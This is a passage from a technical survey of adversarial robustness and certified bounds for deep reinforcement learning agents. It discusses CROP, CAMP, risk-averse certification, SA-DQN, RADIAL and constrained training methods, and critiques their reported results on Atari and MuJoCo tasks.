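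Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, bounded the return under a limit for each step. Their expectation bound uses the fact that averaging over noise makes the expected return change gradually as the perturbations grow. If returns lie between $J_{\min}$ and $J_{\max}$, the bound is

$$\text{mean return under noise}-\frac{J_{\max}-J_{\min}}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\;\epsilon\sqrt H.$$

This bound is usually loose because it depends on the full range of possible returns, even if the agent's returns hardly vary. At $\epsilon\sqrt H=1.26\sigma$, it subtracts the whole range, so it guarantees nothing.

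Their percentile bound is much tighter. It uses a low percentile of the returns without an attack to bound a higher percentile under attack:

$$p'=\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\epsilon\sqrt H/\sigma\right)$$

For the median and $\epsilon\sqrt H=\sigma$, $p'$ is about 0.16, so the median return under attack is at least as high as the 16th percentile without an attack. In *ReCePS*, Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) object that CROP covers only attackers who don't adapt. Kumar and colleagues' theorem removes this limitation for the percentile bound, because it gives the same formula for an adaptive attacker with a total budget of $\epsilon\sqrt H$.

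CROP also includes a tree search for deterministic environments, like the one used to compute absolute worst-case reward. For this search, the agent averages its Q-values over many noisy copies of each observation. The gap between the two highest averages gives a radius within which changes to the observation cannot change the action.

Wu and colleagues certified nine kinds of agents. RADIAL-DQN had the best certificates on Freeway, and SA-DQN had the best on Pong. On Freeway, more noise steadily improved the bounds for these two methods but hardly helped standard agents or agents trained with noise or attacks. Training on interval bounds can thus improve certificates that are computed in a different way. Some agents that earned the same reward under PGD had very different certificates.

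### CAMP: from the return to the Q-values

CROP and policy smoothing certify agents that have already been trained. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) introduced CAMP (certified-radius-maximizing policy), which changes the training of DQN agents to improve their certificates. For a target return $\xi$, the certified radius of the return is the largest attack budget at which the expected return is guaranteed not to fall below $\xi$.

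Finding the exact radius takes a numerical search, which a network can't train on directly. Wang and colleagues therefore derived a simpler radius. If returns lie between $J_{\min}$ and $J_{\max}$ and the mean return under noise is $\bar J$, the expected return stays at or above $\xi$ for budgets up to

$$\sigma\left[\Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{\bar J-J_{\min}}{J_{\max}-J_{\min}}\right)-\Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{\xi-J_{\min}}{J_{\max}-J_{\min}}\right)\right].$$

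CartPole returns run from 0 to 200. For a target of 100, a mean return of 180 gives a radius of $1.28\sigma$, and a mean of 190 gives $1.64\sigma$.

The next step links this radius to individual actions. Let $\bar Q_1$ and $\bar Q_2$ be the highest and second-highest Q-values after averaging over the noise, and let $l$ and $u$ be limits on these averages. As in CROP, the best action stays the same for perturbations up to

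$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{\bar Q_1-l}{u-l}\right)-\Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{\bar Q_2-l}{u-l}\right)\right].$$

With limits of 0 and 10 and averages of 8 and 5, the radius is $0.42\sigma$. It doubles if the second average falls to 2. If the perturbation at every step stays within that step's radius, no action changes and the optimal expected return doesn't fall.

This argument motivates the training loss, but the final certificate does not rely on it. The per-step radius applies to an agent that averages its Q-values over the noise, whereas the certified agent acts on a single noisy observation. Policy smoothing also uses only returns, not Q-values. A wider gap between Q-values therefore improves the certificate only if it helps the agent earn better returns under noise.

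### The surrogate loss and policy imitation

CAMP widens the gap with the loss

$$L_{\text{rob}}=\lambda\max\left(0,\;\eta-\left[Q(s+e,a_1)-Q(s+e,a_2)\right]\right),$$

where $e$ is random noise and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the network's two highest-rated actions. The target gap $\eta$ is the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values in the current batch. RADIAL's overlap loss covers every observation in a box, but CAMP's loss uses one random observation at a time and involves no certified bound.

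Adding this loss to ordinary DQN training made the Q-values too high. Raising the value of the network's preferred action lowers the loss, and DQN uses the highest next value in its targets, so the error can compound. Policy imitation avoids this by training two networks. A reference network learns ordinary Q-values from noisy observations. The primary network, which becomes the final agent, learns to copy the reference network's preferences while widening the gap.

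A softmax converts each network's Q-values into action probabilities, and a cross-entropy loss trains the network to match the reference network's probabilities. If the reference Q-values are 5.0 and 4.8, the target probabilities are about 0.55 and 0.45. The robustness loss applies only if the reference network's Q-value for $a_1$ is also at least as high as its Q-value for $a_2$. This keeps CAMP from reinforcing a preference that the reference Q-values contradict.

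Once the gap exceeds the reference network's gap, widening it further raises the imitation loss and lowers the robustness loss. In CartPole, which has two actions, the imitation loss rises with a slope of less than 0.5 when the networks agree on the better action, while the robustness loss falls with a slope of magnitude $\lambda$. For any $\lambda$ of at least 0.5, the gap should therefore keep growing until it reaches $\eta$, as far as the network can represent it. This may explain why Wang and colleagues found mostly similar certificates for values of $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 16.

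On Atari, the reference network trained for 10 million steps, and a copy of it then trained with CAMP for another million. The copy's returns dropped at first but recovered within 200,000 steps.

### Up to twice the certified return

Wang and colleagues compared CAMP with DQN agents trained on noisy observations. On some tasks, they also compared it with NoisyNet, which adds noise to the network's weights. They used policy smoothing to certify each agent over 10,000 episodes.

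CAMP's largest improvement was on a version of CartPole in which the agent sees the last five observations. At $\sigma=0.4$, it doubled the certified return for budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. It also gave higher bounds at every other noise level on CartPole and did much better than both baselines on Highway, a driving simulation. The gains were smaller on Pong, Freeway and BankHeist.

The Atari budgets were also small compared with the attacks in earlier sections. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, CAMP's advantage on one-point Pong was most noticeable for total budgets between 0.04 and 0.25. Changing every pixel of a single 84-by-84 image by 1/255, which the PGD tests of RADIAL-DQN allowed at every step, requires a budget of $84/255\approx0.33$. But a budget of 0.25 lets an attacker change one pixel by a quarter of its brightness range, which those tests did not allow.

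CAMP agents also earned higher returns under PGD and a stronger variant, AutoPGD, in most of the tests with noise-trained agents. On Highway, these attacks sharply reduced the returns of agents trained only with noise, while noise-trained CAMP agents kept theirs. Part of the evidence that CAMP widens the gap between the two highest action values is weak. Across 10,000 CartPole episodes, the smallest gap was 0 for the baselines and a few CAMP agents, and at most 0.0002 for the other CAMP agents. Small minimum gaps are expected because a continuous network's two highest action values must be equal wherever its preferred action changes.

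The comparison also leaves out RADIAL-DQN and SA-DQN, the agents that did best in CROP's tests on Freeway and Pong. The results show that CAMP improves on training with noise alone, but not whether it beats training on interval bounds.

### Risk-averse training and exponential utility

CAMP tries to keep actions stable so that the agent earns more under noise. In September 2026, Li and colleagues, a different team from the one behind CAR-DQN, tested the other way to raise the bound, which is to make returns less variable. They trained agents to maximise the exponential utility of the return $R$:

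$$U_\beta=\frac1\beta\log\mathbb E\left[e^{\beta R}\right]\approx\mathbb E[R]+\frac\beta2\mathrm{Var}[R]$$

The approximation holds for $\beta$ close to zero. A negative $\beta$ penalises variable returns, and more negative values penalise them more. Suppose one policy always earns 1 and another earns 0 or 2.4 with equal probability. At $\beta=-0.1$, the second policy has a utility of 1.13, so the agent prefers it. At $\beta=-0.7$, its utility is only 0.75, so the agent prefers the certain reward.

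This objective includes no attack or certified bound. Li and colleagues compute the bound after training, using a method that extends ReCePS to exponential utility.

### The divergence relaxation and its dual

Let $p$ be the distribution of noisy episodes without an attack. An attack changes $p$ to another distribution $q$, but the set of distributions that attacks can produce is hard to search. ReCePS replaces this set with a larger, simpler one that contains every distribution within distance $\epsilon'$ of $p$. The distance is a $\phi$-divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and the attack budget determines $\epsilon'$. The lowest expected return in the larger set is a lower bound on the expected return under any allowed attack.

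For one such divergence, total variation distance, the threshold is $\epsilon'=2\Phi(\epsilon/2\sigma)-1$, where $\epsilon$ is now the budget for the episode. The worst distribution moves probability $\epsilon'$ from the best episodes to the worst. In the earlier example with returns of 0, 100 and 200, a budget of $\sigma/2$ gives $\epsilon'\approx0.197$. Moving that probability from 200 to 0 lowers the expected return from 150 to about 111. Kumar and colleagues' formula gives a tighter bound of 119.

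Mu and colleagues nevertheless report higher bounds than policy smoothing on CartPole and Freeway, using a different divergence. With exact return probabilities, no valid method that uses only these probabilities could give a higher bound than Kumar and colleagues' calculation, because in a one-step game where the reward falls steadily as one noisy coordinate rises, an attacker can lower the expected return to that bound. The reported advantage must therefore come from how the methods handle a finite number of episodes, or from an error.

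For risk-averse certificates, Li and colleagues replace the return with $-e^{\beta R}$, since an attacker who wants to lower the utility must raise the average of $e^{\beta R}$. The dual form of the problem needs only two numbers, $\xi$ (no longer the target return) and $\eta$:

$$\max_{\xi>0,\;\eta}\ \xi\left(\eta-\mathbb E_p\left[\phi^*\left(\eta+\epsilon'+\frac{e^{\beta R}}{\xi}\right)\right]\right)$$

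Here $\phi^*$ is a function derived from the chosen divergence. The average is over episodes without an attack, so ordinary simulation can estimate it. Any choice of $\xi$ and $\eta$ gives a valid bound, so the method uses a small sample to find good values and a larger, fresh sample to compute the bound at 99% confidence. Mu and colleagues used 1,000 and 10,000 episodes for these two steps.

Li and colleagues assume that the attacker perturbs only the first observation. This assumption is unnecessary for the two kinds of budget they test, because Kumar and colleagues' theorem limits how much the attack can change any event's probability, even if it continues after the first observation. A more serious concern is that the printed algorithm applies the exponential function after every reward instead of once to the total. If the software does the same, the reported numbers are not bounds on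 the stated utility.

### More risk aversion helps up to a point

The experiments covered CartPole, Lunar Lander (in which the agent lands a spacecraft) and a machine replacement problem, with noise standard deviations of 0.2, 0.05 and 0.5 respectively. Li and colleagues trained policies with different values of $\beta$, then certified them for both expected return and exponential utility.

On Lunar Lander, the certified expected return gradually rose as the training value of $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. Risk-averse agents generally had higher bounds than agents trained for expected return, especially at larger budgets. The pattern was similar on CartPole and also appeared when the certificates measured exponential utility.

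The formula for normally distributed returns suggests why. The bound subtracts $B/\sigma$ standard deviations from the mean, so reducing variability raises the bound more when the budget $B$ is larger. Beyond some level of caution, though, the bound loses more from the lower mean return than it gains from the lower variability.

At the largest budgets, however, the comparison gives little information about typical episodes. Li and colleagues tested Lunar Lander with budgets up to 1, which is 20 times the standard deviation of the noise. Even at a budget of 0.2, the total variation bound moves 95% of the probability to the worst episodes, so it depends almost entirely on the lowest possible return. The bound is sound only if this return is known from the rules of the task, because sampled episodes may not include the worst one.

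In the machine replacement problem, a machine deteriorates through ten levels. Repairing it early costs 2, waiting costs nothing, and a forced repair at the last level costs 5. The bounds again rose with risk aversion and fell at $\beta=-0.8$. Li and colleagues attribute the rise to earlier repairs, which make the decision less sensitive to errors in the observed condition. However, under the transition formula as printed, the machine never reaches the last level, so the best policy would be never to repair it. The formula is probably misprinted, since the task would otherwise be trivial.

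Li and colleagues describe their work as the first to improve the certificates of reinforcement learning policies, but CAMP already did this in 2025. They didn't compare their method with CAMP. The two could be used together, since CAMP changes how the agent separates its actions and risk-averse training changes which returns it prefers.

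## How the objectives change values and behaviour

Two agents with the same score can assign different Q-values to the same actions, move differently and fail under different changes to their input. Some of these differences follow directly from the training loss, while others appear only in tests that go beyond measuring reward under the usual attacks.

### A fixed margin inflates Q-values

SA-DQN adds the following penalty to the DQN loss, with $c=1$:

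$$\max\left\{\max_{\hat s\in B_\epsilon(s)}\max_{y\neq a^*}\left[Q(\hat s,y)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\right],\;-c\right\}$$

$a^*$ is the action with the highest Q-value on the clean observation. The penalty reaches its minimum only when the Q-value of $a^*$ exceeds that of every other action by at least 1 at every observation in the box. If the true values of $a^*$ and another action differ by less than 1, correct Q-values can't meet this condition, even if perturbations have no effect on the network. To meet it, the network has to raise the higher value or lower the other one.

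In the example network from the first section, the clean Q-values are 1.05 and 0.8, and the gap between the two actions' Q-values never falls below 0.2 inside the box. The agent is already safe, but SA-DQN would keep widening the smallest gap until it had grown by another 0.8.

Even a weak penalty can change Q-values substantially because errors compound through DQN's targets. If the penalty keeps the best action's Q-value 0.005 above its target in every state and $\gamma=0.99$, the total error settles at $0.005/(1-\gamma)=0.5$.

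RADIAL sets its margin to half the clean gap, so the network can meet it by narrowing the two Q-value ranges without changing the clean Q-values. Training can still bias the Q-values somewhat, but the pressure to move them apart ends once the ranges are narrow enough.

Oikarinen and colleagues checked Q-values for bias on one episode of Freeway. At each step, they took the agent's predicted Q-value and subtracted the discounted reward it went on to collect. SA-DQN's predictions were consistently too high, and its bias was larger than RADIAL-DQN's. A fixed margin should work poorly on Freeway because a wrong move often delays the next point by only a step or two. At $\gamma=0.99$, each step of delay lowers the value by about 1%, which is far less than a margin of 1.

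One episode of one game is weak evidence, although it is consistent with the argument from the loss. Inflated values also don't necessarily reduce reward, because the agent's choice depends only on which action has the highest value.

### The ranking of the other actions

Korkmaz (2021), in *Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function For Non-Optimal Actions*, proposed a test for the Q-values of actions that the agent would not normally choose. The agent plays as usual, except that in a randomly chosen share of states it has to take its second-ranked action. The performance drop is

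$$P=\frac{\text{normal score}-\text{score with forced actions}}{\text{normal score}-\text{lowest possible score}}.$$

In tests over 10 episodes, SA-DQN lost more than a standard agent. On BankHeist, the standard agent's drop never exceeded 0.55, even when it had to take its second-choice action in a large share of states.

Korkmaz (2026), in *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the test with the worst-ranked action and also included CAR-DQN. If the Q-values rank actions correctly, taking the worst-ranked action should reduce performance more than taking the second-ranked one. The table gives the performance drop for the second-ranked action and then the worst-ranked one, averaged over all shares of states from 0 to 1. Its original caption doesn't name the robust training method.

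| Game | Standard agent | Certified-trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.191 / 0.398 | 0.449 / 0.311 |
| RoadRunner | 0.247 / 0.393 | 0.414 / 0.345 |
| Freeway | 0.302 / 0.311 | 0.351 / 0.241 |

In all three games, taking the action that certified-trained agents ranked worst hurt performance less than taking the one they ranked second-best. The standard agents ranked the two actions correctly, though the difference in performance was small on Freeway. Korkmaz concludes that robust training leaves agents with essentially random values for the actions they don't choose.

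The word "random" overstates these results. A Q-value predicts the return if the agent deviates once and then follows its policy, but this test makes the agent deviate repeatedly. When a high share of actions is forced, the score depends on how well the agent copes with repeated mistakes, which Q-values aren't meant to predict. Forcing the second-ranked action could also cause a large drop because the best action really is much better than the rest in the states that agent visits. The reversed order in one of Korkmaz's comparisons is harder to explain, because forcing the worst-ranked action lowered the score less than forcing the second-ranked one at every share of states, including small ones.

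Korkmaz reports the same pattern for RADIAL-DQN on RoadRunner in *Supplementary Material of How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*. RADIAL-DQN also assigned higher Q-values to its best actions than a standard agent did, which Korkmaz interprets as overestimation. The apparent conflict with the Freeway result may arise because the two studies measured different things. Oikarinen and colleagues compared predictions with the rewards that followed, and found only that RADIAL's bias was smaller than SA-DQN's. Korkmaz compared two agents' predictions with each other. The standard agent's values may have been too low, so comparing predictions with later rewards is the better test of bias. RADIAL could still overestimate on other games.

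An agent that always takes its top-ranked action is unaffected by errors in how it ranks the other actions. But greedy worst-case reward relies on the full ranking, so these errors can make an agent look more robust than it is.

### Why the ranking could go wrong

Korkmaz's 2021 explanation was that robust training emphasizes keeping the top action in place more than estimating values accurately. The 2026 paper adds a small task in which slightly wrong values give a lower total loss than the correct ones.

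The task has two states and three actions. In each state the best action is worth 1, the second-best $\delta$ and the third-best slightly less, $\eta$. The action that is best in one state is third-best in the other, and the remaining action is second-best in both. A linear Q-function uses the same weights for an action in both states. Robust training can widen the lead of the best actions by multiplying their weights by $1+\lambda$ and the runner-up's by $1-\lambda$. However, increasing an action's weights also raises its value in the state where it ranks third.

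For $\delta=0.2$, $\eta=0.19$ and $\lambda=0.04$, the values change from 1, 0.2 and 0.19 to 1.04, 0.192 and about 0.198. The best action is overestimated, and the other two have swapped ranks. The squared error of the Q-values grows with $\lambda^2$, while the penalty falls roughly in proportion to $\lambda$, so some distortion lowers the total loss for any positive penalty weight.

With a small weight, though, only a small distortion of the values lowers the total loss, and it can change the order only of actions with nearly equal value. Liang and colleagues chose SA-DQN's weight from 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02, so this example alone can't explain the large differences on Atari. The example also doesn't apply to RADIAL, because with these numbers and $\epsilon$ up to 0.2, RADIAL's overlap loss for the best action is already zero at the correct values.

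A second example in the paper shows that a linear Q-function sometimes can't be both exact and robust. Korkmaz makes it robust by raising one estimate from $\epsilon/10$ to 0.8, an 80-fold overestimate for $\epsilon=0.1$. This overestimate isn't necessary, because lowering the worse action's estimate in that state from 0 to −0.02 also keeps the ranking stable within the radius and overestimates nothing.

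### Two ways of walking

WocaR-PPO and PA-ATLA-PPO earned almost the same natural reward on Walker2d, but with different gaits. Liang and colleagues released videos in which the WocaR-PPO agent walks with its body lowered, while the PA-ATLA-PPO agent hops on one leg. They describe the lowered walk as more intuitive and suggest that the hopping may indicate overfitting to a particular attacker.

The Walker2d scores don't support that suggestion. An agent that had overfitted to PA-AD, the attacker PA-ATLA trains against, should do well under PA-AD and worse under other attacks. The hopping agent scored 3,450 under SA-RL and 2,248 under PA-AD. It was furthest behind WocaR-PPO under PA-AD, by 474 points. Hopper provides better evidence of overfitting, because PA-ATLA-PPO did much worse there under SA-RL than under PA-AD.

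Each video shows a single agent, and another training run of either method might have produced a different gait. The task rewards forward speed however the robot achieves it, so an agent could learn to hop even without an attacker. A low body is not obviously safer either, since the episode ends if the torso drops too far.

The videos are useful for choosing what to measure. Researchers could record torso height and foot contacts for many agents trained with each method, then check whether the agents that walk lower lose less reward under the same attacks.

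### When the safest policy ignores its input

A network whose outputs don't depend on its input has perfectly tight bounds. If a Q-network gives each action a fixed advantage, each action's range shrinks to a single point and RADIAL's overlap loss is zero, at any radius and for any margin factor $c$ up to 1. The agent then takes the same action whatever the image shows, and only the nominal loss discourages this.

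Whether training favours a network that uses the picture to choose actions depends on the weights of the two losses. RADIAL-DQN multiplies the nominal loss by 0.8 and the adversarial loss by 0.2. Suppose a network that uses the picture has a nominal loss of 0.01 and an adversarial loss of 0.1, for a total of 0.028. Suppose also that a network with fixed advantages, which ignores the picture when it chooses actions, has a nominal loss of 0.03 and no adversarial loss. Its total is 0.024, so training favours it. A stricter margin or looser bounds raise only the first network's adversarial loss.

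The dueling design further reduces the accuracy lost in this outcome. RADIAL bounds only the advantage branch, so the other branch can still use the image to estimate the state's value. The network loses only its estimates of the differences between actions, which are often small compared with the value itself.

This would explain why the RADIAL-DQN agents with $c=0.75$ and the strict-bound agent scored the same on Freeway at every attack radius. SA-DQN on BankHeist may be another case. It scored about 1,237 with a method that computes tighter bounds but needs more computation, whereas with IBP it scored zero with or without an attack. RADIAL-DQN did about equally well on BankHeist with either kind of bound, which fits its less demanding margin.

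A flat score doesn't prove that an agent ignores its input. RADIAL-DQN also scored 21 at every radius on Pong, where it could hardly win every point without following the ball. Flat scores are suspicious when they are also low. One could test this directly by showing the agent images from unrelated moments of the game and counting how often its action changes. Oikarinen and colleagues report no such test.

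Too much caution can also reduce reward without causing a complete collapse. In risk-averse training on Lunar Lander, the certified return rose as risk aversion increased, then fell.

### Brightness, rotation and compression

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested standard, SA-DQN and RADIAL agents on images with ordinary distortions that did not depend on the agent or its network. These included changes in brightness and contrast (each pixel value $x$ becomes $\alpha x+\beta$), compression artefacts, blur, shifts of a pixel or two and small rotations (1.4 degrees on BankHeist and 3 on Pong).

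The table gives the share of reward lost, where 1 means the agent fell to the game's minimum score. Each entry lists the mean over 10 runs for the standard agent, SA-DQN and RADIAL, in that order.

| Distortion | BankHeist | Pong |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.971 / 0.881 / 0.959 | 0.996 / 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Compression | 0.984 / 0.960 / 1.000 | 0.962 / 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Rotation | 1.000 / 1.000 / 0.992 | 0.990 / 1.000 / 1.000 |
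| Blur | 0.983 / 0.003 / 0.985 | 1.000 / 0.805 / 0.901 |

Almost every agent failed almost completely, so these results are weak evidence about which kind of training is better. The one large difference favours robust training, since blur barely reduced SA-DQN's performance on BankHeist. Korkmaz had used the same settings to show that standard agents are fragile, which explains why the robust agents could not do much worse than them.

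The evidence favouring standard agents comes from a second set of tests, which varied the strength of each distortion. The standard agents lost less reward than the robust agents over a wide range of settings. When $\beta$ was between 3.1 and 20, the robust agent's performance collapsed while the standard agent's barely changed.

The lower end of that range is surprising. The values of $\beta$ suggest a pixel scale from 0 to 255, so an attacker with a radius of 5/255 could add 3.1 to every pixel. SA-DQN had already failed under PGD at that radius on Pong, so a collapse there would not be surprising. But it had kept 91% of its reward on BankHeist, so a collapse there would mean either that PGD had failed to find a uniform change in brightness or that the two studies prepared their agents or images differently.

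Defenders of bound-based training can reply that its certificates never covered such distortions, since even a rotation of 1.4 degrees can change pixels by far more than the training radius of 1/255. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave changes in brightness and contrast to future work. Liang and colleagues also consider only bounded changes to each observation, and mention attacks that cover part of an image with a patch as a separate problem.

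The reply is correct about the certificates, but it doesn't explain why robust agents would do worse than standard ones. Korkmaz suggests that adversarial perturbations mostly add fine detail to an image, so training against them makes agents more vulnerable to other kinds of change. SA-DQN's result under blur fits this idea, because blur removes fine detail. But the idea fits bound-based training less well than training on concrete attacks, because interval bounds cover every observation in the allowed box, including those with smooth changes such as a uniform shift in brightness of up to $\epsilon$.

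Robust training may also move an agent's weak points instead of removing them. For each state an agent visits, *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) computes the direction in which a small change to the image most quickly weakens the agent's preference for its chosen action. It then finds the direction that best matches these directions across many states. SA-DQN's sensitive directions differed from those of standard agents and varied much more over time. The method identifies the directions in which an agent is sensitive, but not how large a change would alter its action.

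Results on unfamiliar ProcGen levels are more favourable to robust training, which neither harmed nor improved generalisation on FruitBot. When the agents always took their most likely action, RADIAL-PPO and plain PPO both scored about 26 on the full distribution of levels. RADIAL-PPO's score fell by about 2 points from the training levels and plain PPO's by about 4, because RADIAL-PPO had scored lower on the training levels. New levels change a game's layout but not how the camera or screen renders it, so an agent could cope well with them and still fail when the picture becomes slightly brighter.

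## The objectives in one framework and under later tests

SA-PPO trains on the change a perturbation can make to the policy's actions, RADIAL-PPO on a bound on the policy's one-step loss, and WocaR-PPO on the value of the policy's actions under attack. In September 2026, Andam and colleagues related all three to the return that an optimal attacker can take away, and treated robustness as a constraint instead of a penalty. They also retested the older methods, as two studies had done in 2025. Many of the original scores and rankings did not hold up in these tests.

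### Three bounds on the same loss

Let $G$ be the gap $J(\pi)-J(\tilde\pi)$ between the clean and attacked returns, and $\bar D$ the average total variation distance between the clean and attacked action probabilities. SA-PPO's bound is then $G\le\alpha\bar D$ with $\alpha=2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, and RADIAL's adds its one-step loss to a similar term. For WocaR-RL, Andam and colleagues derived

$$G\ \le\ -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\pi,\,a\sim\pi}\left[\tilde A(s,a)\right]+2\alpha\bar D,$$

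where $\tilde A(s,a)$ is the worst-attack value of an action minus the worst-attack value of the state. Because $\bar D$ appears in every bound, they argue, adding SA-PPO's penalty should make both RADIAL and WocaR-RL more robust.

The argument works for RADIAL, but the WocaR-RL inequality adds nothing to the SA bound. By a standard identity, which the paper uses in another proof, the first term equals $-G$. The inequality then becomes $G\le-G+2\alpha\bar D$, which simplifies to $G\le\alpha\bar D$. Because the first term is $-G$, lowering it would widen the gap.

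Another theorem in the paper gives a better reason to combine the two. It shows that an update can't lower the return under attack if the new policy favours actions with high worst-attack advantages by enough to outweigh two penalties, one that grows with $\bar D$ and one that grows with the size of the update. $\bar D$ matters because an action that is good under attack helps only if the attacked agent still takes it.

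All three bounds are loose. In the ledge example, suppose the robot always steps onto the ledge and a perturbation there reverses its move. Its return falls from 0.9 to −0.9, a loss of 1.8. The SA bound on this loss is 18, and the other two are both 34.2. The bounds can help identify which quantities to reduce, but they don't give a useful limit on the loss.

### A multiplier in place of a fixed weight

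The older methods add a robustness loss to the ordinary one with a fixed weight, which researchers usually choose by training many agents. Andam and colleagues instead maximise the clean return subject to a limit on the damage from an attack. They call the approach RaC (robustness as a constraint) and tested three versions:

- RaC-SA requires the SA bound on the gap to stay below a share $\eta$ of the current return, for example 20%.
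- RaC-Radial applies the same limit to the RADIAL bound.
- RaC-Mono requires the worst-case return not to fall from one update to the next. Like WocaR-RL, it uses worst-attack values.

As in CAROL, a multiplier $\lambda$ weights the constraint. It grows while the agent violates the constraint and shrinks otherwise. A hand-set penalty weight corresponds to a fixed $\lambda$.

In practice, the limit may be too strict to satisfy. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $\eta=0.2$, RaC-SA requires $\bar D\le0.001$, because a discounted return can't exceed $100\,R_{\max}$. The software estimates $\bar D$ from the KL divergence. For a robot with one motor and a policy of fixed spread, the limit would allow the mean action to shift by only about 0.2% of a standard deviation. If no useful policy is that stable, $\lambda$ will rise to its maximum and then act as another fixed weight. The experiments set that maximum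 at 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 or 1.

The published training curves show returns but not $\lambda$, so they can't show whether $\lambda$ stayed at its maximum throughout training. If it had, the tolerance $\eta$ should have made little difference, but it did seem to affect the results. With $\eta$ at 10%, 20% and 50%, RaC-Radial scored 888, 4,680 and 3,769 on HalfCheetah under Robust Sarsa, though chance differences between training runs could also explain these scores. The method still needs tuning, since a user has to choose the tolerance, the maximum $\lambda$ and how fast $\lambda$ changes.

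### Estimating attacked returns from clean episodes

A companion paper by Andam and colleagues introduces Advis (adversarial importance sampling), which extends RADIAL-PPO's worst-case policy from single actions to whole stretches of an episode. Importance sampling estimates how one policy would perform from episodes that another policy generated. Each episode gets a weight that shows how much more or less likely it would have been under the new policy. Advis uses

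$$w=\prod_t\frac{\pi^{\text{wc}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ is RADIAL's worst-case policy. The weighted average of the recorded returns then estimates the return under attack. Training can maximise this estimate or penalise its distance from the clean return. No version of the loss was best on every robot.

Suppose the robot on the ledge moves right in 5% of clean episodes, and a perturbation could raise this to 60%. Episodes with a move to the right get a weight of $0.6/0.05=12$, and the others get $0.4/0.95\approx0.42$. The estimated return is $0.95\times0.42\times0.9-0.05\times12\times0.9\approx-0.18$, which is the correct return under that perturbation. Advis multiplies the weights for the step onto the ledge and the move on it, which connects the step to what follows, whereas RADIAL-PPO would treat the two as separate losses.

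The estimate depends on the recorded episodes, so Advis can't detect the danger if none of them contains a move to the right. Products of many ratios also become unstable. For example, twenty steps with a ratio of 0.79 give a weight of about 0.009. Advis therefore works on short windows of each episode, raises the radius gradually and can divide the weights by their sum.

The estimate isn't a certified lower bound either. RADIAL's worst-case policy makes every action with a positive clean advantage less likely. Stepping onto the ledge has such an advantage, so Advis models an attacker who discourages this step, although a real attacker would encourage it.

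### The 2026 results

The two 2026 papers report identical scores for SA-PPO, RADIAL-PPO and WocaR-PPO, so they count as one retest. Each agent used a small network without memory, trained for 2 million steps, and was then tested against 2,328 attackers of the Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD types. The table gives natural reward and the lowest reward against any attacker.

| Method | HalfCheetah, 0.15 | Hopper, 0.075 | Walker2d, 0.05 |
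|---|---|---|---|
| SA | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| RADIAL + SA | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| WocaR | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| WocaR + SA | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
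| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

Liang and colleagues always included a regulariser of the SA type, so the row for WocaR without SA does not represent their method, and the row with SA is the closer match. The comparison shows how much WocaR-RL depends on that regulariser. Without it, the agent did worse than RADIAL on every robot, although Liang and colleagues had considered the worst-attack values decisive.

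Combining the SA penalty with another objective could score much higher than SA alone. On Walker2d, SA alone scored 401 and WocaR alone scored 185, but together they scored 4,444. On Hopper, however, both WocaR and RADIAL added little to SA.

Adjusting the weight during training helped in some cases. RaC-SA did far better than SA on HalfCheetah and Walker2d and slightly worse on Hopper. RaC-Radial beat RADIAL + SA on Hopper and Walker2d but did worse on HalfCheetah. RaC-Mono roughly matched WocaR + SA on two robots but scored 2,841 points lower on Walker2d.

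In its own paper, Advis had the highest worst-case reward on all three robots, but that paper deliberately left the SA penalty out of the competing methods. RADIAL + SA beats Advis by about 500 points on HalfCheetah and 1,800 on Walker2d, while Advis still leads on Hopper. The ranking on Walker2d also depends on a few attackers, because SA did better than Advis when Andam and colleagues averaged over more than the worst 2% of attackers instead of taking the single worst.

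These scores measure what a well-chosen agent can achieve, not what a typical training run produces. The researchers searched many settings with three random seeds and reported the agent that did best under attack. Excluding learning rates that both methods share, the settings listed for RaC-SA allow at least twice as many combinations as those for SA, so RaC-SA had more chances to produce a lucky agent. Each score is an interquartile mean, which excludes the best and worst quarters of episodes. RaC-Radial's 4,644 on Walker2d has a standard deviation of 1,333, so some episodes went much worse.

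### One critic for the agent and its attacker

Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, looked for a way to train an agent against an attacker without collecting extra episodes. Their method, VALT (virtual alternative training), uses SAC (soft actor-critic), an algorithm that learns from a large store of past experience and rewards the agent for varying its actions. The attacker's reward is the negative of the agent's reward, so its value is also the negative of the agent's value. The agent's critic can therefore guide the attacker too, and the attacker needs no reinforcement learning of its own.

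The simulated attacker in VALT does not always pick the worst observation. In the VALT-EPS version, the target for the critic, leaving out the bonus for varied actions, is

$$r+\gamma\left[\kappa\,V_{\text{worst}}(s')+(1-\kappa)\,V_{\text{random}}(s')\right].$$

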